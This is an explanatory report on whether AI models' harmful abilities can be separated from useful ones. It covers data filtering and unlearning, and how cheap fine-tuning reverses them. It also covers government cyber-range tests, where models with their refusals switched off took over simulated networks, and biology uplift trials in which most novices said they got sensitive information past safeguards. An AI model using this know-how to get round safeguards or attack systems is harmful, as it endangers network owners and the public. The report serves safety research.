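AI systems have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and researchers disagree about how much of that improvement will spread to other work. One reason for doubt is that developers can automatically reward a model for writing programs that pass tests, but not for choosing a good research direction.

The measured acceleration fits this explanation. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's estimate for Anthropic likewise covers well-specified tasks.

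However, scores that depend on human judges have also risen. The best automation rate on the freelance projects increased sixfold in nine months, and models got better at designing tests for METR. If gains in mathematics did not carry over at all, these scores should have stayed flat. Developers can also train models directly on work that people have graded, so progress on these tasks does not depend entirely on skills spreading from mathematics.

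How well agents perform a task depends on more than how easy the work is to check. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed most of the complex inference coding, even though code is usually among the easiest work to test. The amount of context a task needs may matter as much, since an agent working on a large company's software has to understand much that isn't in the request.

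The evidence shows that AI systems continue to improve at tasks that can't be checked automatically. Their judgement could be following the same path as coding a year or two later, or it could be improving at a permanently slower rate. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require several years of scores from similar tasks graded to the same standard. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

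Some harmful tasks resemble those on which models have improved fastest. Breaking into computers is one, because an intruder knows at once whether a password works. Planning a long political deception, or deciding which of several accomplices to trust, is more like the work that models still do badly.

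## Whether harmful abilities can be separated from useful ones

Developers would like their systems to get better at programming and biology without getting better at breaking into hospitals' networks or making poisons. If they can do this, a general machine could lack the harmful abilities, and the fourth of the five steps fails. Some people think developers can't, because a harmful task consists of ordinary skills used for a bad purpose. Others think many harms require particular knowledge, which developers can keep out of a model. The evidence mostly favours the first view for hacking and, with large reservations, the second for biology.

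### One skill, two purposes

Defrauding a pensioner by letter and raising money for a hospice by letter both require writing convincingly and guessing what the reader worries about. The first letter is fraud because its claims are false and the money goes to a thief, but neither fact is part of the ability to write letters. Many other harmful tasks also consist of skills that respectable employers pay for, such as finding a weakness or making a plan. Employers also pay for the ability to combine these skills, which a model might lack even if it had each skill separately.

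The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general form of this idea in 2012. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system with great skill of this kind could use it to cure malaria or to make as many paperclips as possible, because working out which actions lead to a result does not depend on whether the result is good.

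Some philosophers object that a truly intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom's definition of intelligence avoids most of this objection, because a system could be very good at planning without moral insight, and a system with that insight might not act on it. The objection matters even less for misuse, where the user supplies the goal.

However, the thesis does not imply that every goal requires the same abilities. A chess program that plans very well at chess can't help someone plan a poisoning. Reaching the fourth step also requires showing that useful and harmful tasks draw on the same skills and knowledge, and the overlap varies a lot between harms.

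In drug discovery, harmful and useful abilities can overlap almost completely, because a program that avoids poisonous molecules has to be able to recognise them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a model that researchers had built to propose new medicines. They changed only its objective, so that it looked for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates. Someone would still have to make and test a candidate to produce a poison.

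Software flaws are a more common case. Suppose a hospital's booking program mishandles some inputs. To find the flaw, a person reads the code, works out what the programmer intended, looks for an input that makes the program do something else, and runs the program on that input to check. The hospital's engineer and an intruder do the same work up to this point. The engineer then rewrites the faulty lines and makes sure that nothing else has broken, while the intruder has to turn the flaw into a way of controlling the system, often by combining it with other flaws.

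A developer might therefore try to remove only the intruder's last steps. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic distinguish finding flaws from building attacks. They were most concerned by the ability of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to turn flaws into components of an attack and join these into a complete one. But defenders build working attacks too, for example to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix first.

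Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, as the subtask argument predicts. Anthropic reports in *Claude Opus 4.7* that it tried to "differentially reduce" hacking ability while training its next release. That model is weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable in general, so the comparison does not show how much Anthropic's attempt achieved.

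### Unlearning

Harmful abilities are more likely to be separable from useful ones when the harm requires particular facts. A brilliant planner who has never studied virology does not know how a given virus behaves, and could not work it out by reasoning alone. A model that lacked such facts might be safe to release even if it reasoned very well.

In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless enough to publish, so a score is only a rough indication of dangerous knowledge. A model can also score well above chance without the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared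 with 25% for random guessing.

Li and colleagues also proposed a method of unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose something it has learned. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, explain that the extra training is meant to keep the model's internal activity the same when it reads ordinary text and move it towards a random pattern when it reads text on the unwanted topic. The model then does badly on questions about that topic and about as well as before on everything else.

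Later work found that unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers test this by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further on chosen texts. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred or fewer steps of fine-tuning consistently undid existing methods. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, mostly reversed a different unlearning method with only 512 passages of text.

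The clearest evidence comes from a related technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted topics. O'Brien and colleagues found that it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text. That text could hardly have taught the model specialist biology, so the model must have retained the knowledge despite circuit breaking.

### Leaving the knowledge out

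O'Brien and colleagues tried never teaching models the knowledge. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model, and for the others they first removed documents that seemed to contain the kind of biology knowledge WMDP tests.

The filter used a list of specialist terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the documents. The strictest version discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small language model read the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

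The unfiltered model got about 50% of the WMDP biology questions right. The filtered models scored at about chance on a harder version of the test, in which a model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biological texts related to the removed material, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods.

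Those steps used about 300 million tokens, or roughly 0.05% of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, since anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and texts that were actually dangerous might cost more.

### Experiments at the laboratories

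Anthropic found a smaller effect in its own experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one with and one without the documents that a classifier had flagged as useful for weapons. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model knew so little about these subjects that there was not much to remove.

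Chen and colleagues also found that filters are hard to evaluate in advance. Their most accurate classifier was a large model prompted with a description of harmful content. When they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the harmful score instead of lowering it. They had compared the classifiers on documents written by a language model, and they suspect that these were too unlike real web pages.

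Rathi and Radford made filtering more precise by removing words and phrases instead of whole documents. If an article about hydroponic farming contains one sentence about food poisoning, their filter can remove that sentence and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The model also scored near chance on medical exam questions, and one of their filtered models, when asked about dry lips, replied that they can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

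Filtering produces a single model, so a company that wants to offer virology to vaccine researchers and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two. Roland and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, avoid this by adding a small removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the network trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the company can switch off for some users. With four modules, one round of training produces a model that can run with any of 16 combinations of modules switched on.

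In an 800-million-parameter model, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering, and it worked better when half of the training text had no subject labels. In that test, the model with modules switched off predicted text on the withheld subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. A filtered model did as well as one that had completed 85%, because the unlabelled papers had slipped through the filter. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says the company has not used the method in any of its products.

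Outsiders know little about how companies train the models they sell. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that it had filtered the training data of its 2025 open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training. Outsiders cannot measure what the filtering achieved without an unfiltered copy of the same model.

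### Putting the knowledge back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how difficult it is to reverse the effects of filtering training data. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as other language models learn from words, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers trained these models with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving them but hardly affected performance on other proteins.

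They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The computing cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters and between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. Even $79 is less than half a percent of the computing cost of training the larger model. They estimate that undoing the filter in Deep Ignorance would also cost less than $100.

These prices apply only if the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Protein sequences are available from public databases, so filtering them out of the training data gives little protection against anyone with the necessary skills. Chan and colleagues describe how the developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect people. Other researchers later fine-tuned the model on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise variants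 of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Filtering gives more protection when the removed material is scarce or secret, but in that case the training data may not have contained much of it anyway.

### Search, documents and reasoning

A model may not need retraining if someone gives it the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly on these questions unless they were given the right summary, in which case they did well. An agent that can search the web could find such papers itself.

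O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, a person could have found it without the model. This is true, but a person without training might not understand the paper, and a model could explain it and apply it to the person's own problem. Their experiment does not show whether a filtered model could do that. They chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary, so the models only had to find the answer in the text.

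A very capable model might also work out facts that nobody has given it, as AI systems have done in proving new theorems. But theorems follow from axioms, whereas how a virus behaves depends on accidents of evolution that people learn about mainly through experiments.

When data on a subject is filtered out, a model can still learn some of what was removed from related data. Maiwald and colleagues compared protein models trained with and without a filter that removed every protein labelled as viral. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Few viral tests were available, so the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much.

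Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow, because the unfiltered models learn the specialist material faster. If general ability made up for missing knowledge, the gap should shrink, so these results are good evidence that size alone does not overcome filtering. However, none of their models had more than 5 billion parameters, and none could search the web or reason at length before answering. A frontier agent that can do both might recover far more of the missing knowledge.

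### What else a filter removes

The filtered models in Deep Ignorance showed no measurable loss in school and college biology. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlap so much with the WMDP questions. Those are also the subjects where a loss is most likely, and a model that scores at chance on questions about viruses would be little help to someone developing a vaccine.

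The other experiments showed a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues could avoid a significant loss by choosing the right threshold, but when they filtered too aggressively, ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most. Rathi and Radford's model became slightly worse at biology, though not at physics or the humanities. Developers lose more useful ability when the harmful subject is closely tied to useful ones. For a company whose customers mostly write software and letters, losing advanced virology may matter little.

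### Why hacking is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for knowledge that is precise and appears in only a small share of documents. Specialist virology qualifies, but skill at finding software flaws does not, because a model can learn it from millions of ordinary programs, bug reports and repairs that never mention an attack. Deleting every hacking manual would leave this material in place, and deleting the material as well would ruin the model's ability to program.

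Missing knowledge is also easier to replace in hacking than in biology, where experiments are slow. A program's code determines what it will do, and a model that has a copy of the program can run it thousands of times to test its guesses.

Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable modules, and removing it seemed to work. But they had trained the module on academic security papers, and they tested the removal by measuring how well the model predicted the text of such papers. A model could lose the vocabulary of security research and still be able to detect that a program mishandles its input. They acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate harmful abilities from useful ones when the two overlap substantially.

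Written fraud is probably the hardest harmful ability to separate from useful ones, because it requires almost no special knowledge. A model that can write a polite reminder about an unpaid bill can also write a fraudulent one.

### Removal and refusal

Most safeguards in today's products try to block harmful uses of a model's abilities rather than remove the abilities. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and may add separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. O'Brien points out in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that refusal training changes what a model tends to do but leaves the knowledge in its weights. Determined users can often get past refusals, but they gain much less if the knowledge is absent.

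Filtering training data is no substitute for training a model to behave well. Other researchers have removed insulting and hateful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being offensive requires no precise knowledge, so a model can do it without seeing many examples. Training on some examples of bad behaviour may even help a model recognise and avoid it.

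A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject may still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical words refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. They think it had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model trained without whole medical documents did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

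A model can refuse some requests and not others, so it could help an engineer repair a booking program and turn an intruder away. But the two may ask for exactly the same thing, since a request, like the ability itself, often does not reveal its purpose. Removing the ability from the model avoids this problem, but it also withholds the knowledge from legitimate users such as vaccine researchers.

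Switchable modules are one way to give trusted users abilities that other users don't get. O'Brien and colleagues suggest another, which is to filter the model's training data and let trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material. Both methods require a company to control the model and check who is using it. The developer of an open-weight model can delete a module before release, but if it leaves the module in for vaccine researchers, everyone else gets it too.

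## Hacking ability and general ability

If hacking and programming share most of their skills, models should get better at both together. Researchers can also measure hacking better than any other harmful ability, because an attack on a test network either works or fails, and they can safely repeat the test on each new model.

### The first simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked AI systems' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

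Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An agent starts with access to the network and must carry out the whole attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

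In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Because the average attack got only six steps further, progress was less sudden than the jump from zero to three complete takeovers made it look. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

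The small company was an easy target. AISI had built weaknesses into the network, nobody was defending it, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The range represents a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2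 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row. The chance of this would have been less than 5% if its true success rate were below about 78%, though the result does not prove that it would always succeed.

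*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to an attack in progress. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines.

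The lack of defenders probably matters most, since a 15-hour attack gives a security team a long time to notice it. The setup error made the network easier to attack than its designers intended, but it presumably helped GPT-5.6 Sol too, so it does not explain why Sol failed and the newer models succeeded. The network was also smaller and tidier than most real ones, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, which could make an attack harder or easier.

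AISI thinks that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could also improve the results. The consultancy Booz Allen found that the harness made a large difference when it tested 18 models on a live network. At first only Claude Mythos got all the way into the network, but a cheap harness then closed the gap, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026).

Sol and GPT-6 Astra appeared only about two months apart, yet the results went from no successes to all successes. When an attack is long, a smaller improvement at each step can produce a change this large. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model cannot retry any of them. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time.

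Tests with a wider range of difficulty show a large but less extreme gain. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports results from one set of challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

### "Critical" and a perfect score

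OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. The Zero Energy test resembles the second, and AISI said the results support the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave both Astra models. The test is much weaker evidence that the models can do the first, which requires success against many real systems.

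Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to SecurityWeek. The benchmark uses 41 real flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript in web browsers. The model receives a description of each flaw and scores points for how much control it gains, up to the ability to run any code. A perfect score therefore shows skill at exploiting flaws, but not at finding them. In a separate evaluation, Astra did find two previously unknown flaws on its own.

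Google DeepMind's agents have also found weaknesses in cryptography. RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, relies on the difficulty of splitting very large numbers into their prime factors. In November 2026 the company announced two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, an old and relatively short size, as Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*. One involves bypassing older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. The research took weeks and human experts guided the agents, so it is weaker evidence than Zero Energy of what a model can do alone. But it suggests that progress in mathematics can lead directly to new methods of attack.

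### Epoch's cyber index

A single benchmark can be too easy or too odd to represent hacking in general. Epoch AI therefore combined about fifteen of them into a cyber index, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the components, which include AISI's challenges and ranges, ExploitBench, and 405 financial programs on the Ethereum network that thieves had exploited. Epoch also adjusted some scores to account for impossible tasks. For example, it treats 65% as full marks on ExploitGym because only an estimated 60–70% of the 898 flaws allow the attack that the benchmark requires.

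Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, and only one tests defence. The index therefore mainly measures attacking skill, and a model could get much better at protecting networks without gaining many points.

By this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

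The cyber index and the general index seem to agree fairly closely. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on both, with 171 for cyber and 169 overall (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-5.5 scored 162 for cyber. Its overall score was roughly 158, judging by the gap Epoch reported between it and GPT-5. Three models are too few for a reliable correlation, and some cyber scores come from only a few tests.

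### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight model on the cyber index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. Barry calculates the lag from such comparisons in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If the lag stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks about as well as GPT-6 Astra by March or April 2027.

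In July, using different tests and older models, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the lag gives defenders time to prepare with the best closed models. The developer of a closed model can monitor and ban its users, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

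However, a steady lag is only an assumption. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview made in April. They had not quite done so by late October, when GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

### By-product or deliberate training

AISI thinks that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Mythos Preview. The Astra models' behaviour on Zero Energy fits this view. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they had learned from different systems and built their own tools, as a good engineer does when investigating a fault.

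Models' cyber and software abilities have also improved at similar speeds. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. METR's recent figure for software tasks, at 50% reliability, is a doubling every 3.6 months. But growing budgets could produce both trends, so their similarity is only weak evidence that the abilities are linked.

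Models that are good at programming but not especially good at hacking would be better evidence against the by-product view. Meta's Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, may be an example. On software engineering benchmarks, it scores higher than open-weight models of similar size and is competitive with some larger ones. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the model's hacking ability with that of three other open-weight models.

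| Model | Capture-the-flag challenges solved (of 40) | Average steps completed on 10 practice machines | Meta's own attack challenges solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 54% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10 | 54% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 42% | 2 |
| Code World Model | 10 | 41% | 1 |

The results are mixed. Code World Model equalled Qwen3-Coder, which has 15 times as many parameters, on the capture-the-flag challenges, as one would expect if programming skill carries over to hacking. But it did clearly worse on the practice machines. All four models were weak hackers; none completely broke into any of the ten machines, and they had only 15 minutes per attempt. Small differences between weak models are limited evidence about what makes the strongest models good at hacking.

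On the general index, open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with six to seven months for cyber in October. An open-weight model may therefore be worse at hacking than a closed model with the same general score. This could be because the leading closed laboratories do more security training, or because hacking requires long independent work, at which open-weight models may be weaker whatever the subject. When GLM-5.2 got stuck on The Last Ones, AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The two lags cover different months, so the difference between them may not be real.

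Epoch distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. The difference presumably comes from training that Anthropic did in between, but outsiders do not know whether that training involved security, ordinary programming or both.

To settle the question, a laboratory would have to train two copies of a frontier model, one of them without security tasks. Without that experiment, the most likely explanation is that general programming and reasoning account for most of the improvement in hacking ability, and security training adds to it. If so, leaving out the security training would slow the improvement but not stop it. Companies also have a good commercial reason to keep that training, because defenders want models that understand attacks.

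### Finding flaws in order to repair them

In April, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software and offered them up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws in their own code. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks.

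Some of this increase may come from the extra money rather than a better model. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and the organisations might have found many of the same ones by using those models more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools had already found what Mythos Preview could find. If so, this suggests that a thorough search can leave later attackers much less to discover, which is encouraging for defenders.

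Mythos Preview's clearer advantage was in telling real flaws from false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by building a working attack. Maintainers could then spend less time on harmless reports.

By November, according to Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). His colleague Dave Chismon has argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

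A fix also protects only the people who have installed it. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Firefox's developers had already written fixes for the flaws, but the fixes had not yet reached users.

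## Biology and persuasion: trials with human participants

Researchers can measure a model's hacking ability without human participants, because the model can carry out the whole attack. A biological weapon requires a person to do laboratory work, and persuasion can only be measured on people. The best evidence in these two fields therefore comes from trials that compare participants who use or talk to an AI model with participants who do not. These trials take months and are expensive, so there are few of them, and the main ones used models that are now more than a year old.

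### Written tests in virology

Tests without human participants are much cheaper. One is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

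Chan and colleagues report that in 2025 the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. The virologists could look things up but could not consult colleagues or language models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model beat 94% of them.

The virologists' score is low partly because the marking is strict. If a question has seven statements and a virologist has an independent 80% chance of judging each one correctly, the chance of getting all seven right is 0.8^7, or about 21%. A model with an 89% chance on each statement would get all seven right about 44% of the time. A doubled score can therefore reflect a fairly modest difference in knowledge.

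The latest scores come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's new model with 12 other open-weight models. The expert figures for the last three tests are upper limits, because the report gives only a score above the average or median expert's.

| Test | Typical expert | Best of the 13 models | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (text-only questions) | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52%, joint 3rd |
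| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | below 31% | 61% (Beam) | 61%, 1st |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | below 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5%, 8th |
| World-Class Biology | below 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9%, 8th |

Scores have risen along with general capability. Several models that anyone can download now do better on virology than the leading model of early 2025, although the test has changed slightly since then. Among models of the same period, the ranking follows general capability much less closely. GLM-5.2, for example, beat its successor, GLM-5.3, on the VCT. The test has only 107 questions, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about nine points either way, and small differences in rank mean little. Beam came only eleventh on two tests that required it to solve DNA design problems with software, so a high score on a written test does not guarantee skill at practical work, even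 when that work is done on a computer.

Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", meaning Beam adds little to what comparable open-weight models already offer. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, but a long series of models could each receive this rating while the abilities available to everyone kept increasing.

### Novices at a computer

A model's knowledge helps a novice only if the novice can extract and use it. Early trials found little benefit. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

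In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report*. In Anthropic's own trials, participants who used AI did notably better than those who did not, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Trials of this kind typically had only eight to ten participants.

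Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial with eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI help and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks either with AI help or without it. The AI users could consult several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

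Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

This is a very large effect, but much of it probably reflects the models' own test scores. A novice who copied a model's answers would have looked like an expert. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so some novices must have rejected good answers or asked poor questions. The trial is strong evidence that novices can obtain expert answers, but much weaker evidence that they can act on them.

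### Novices in a laboratory

The research group Active Site tested this directly in the summer of 2025, in a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had already received four hours of training in using language models.

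The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks used harmless materials to represent parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

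The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully (regular attenders only) | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by one person on the main measure. The ratio of their success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

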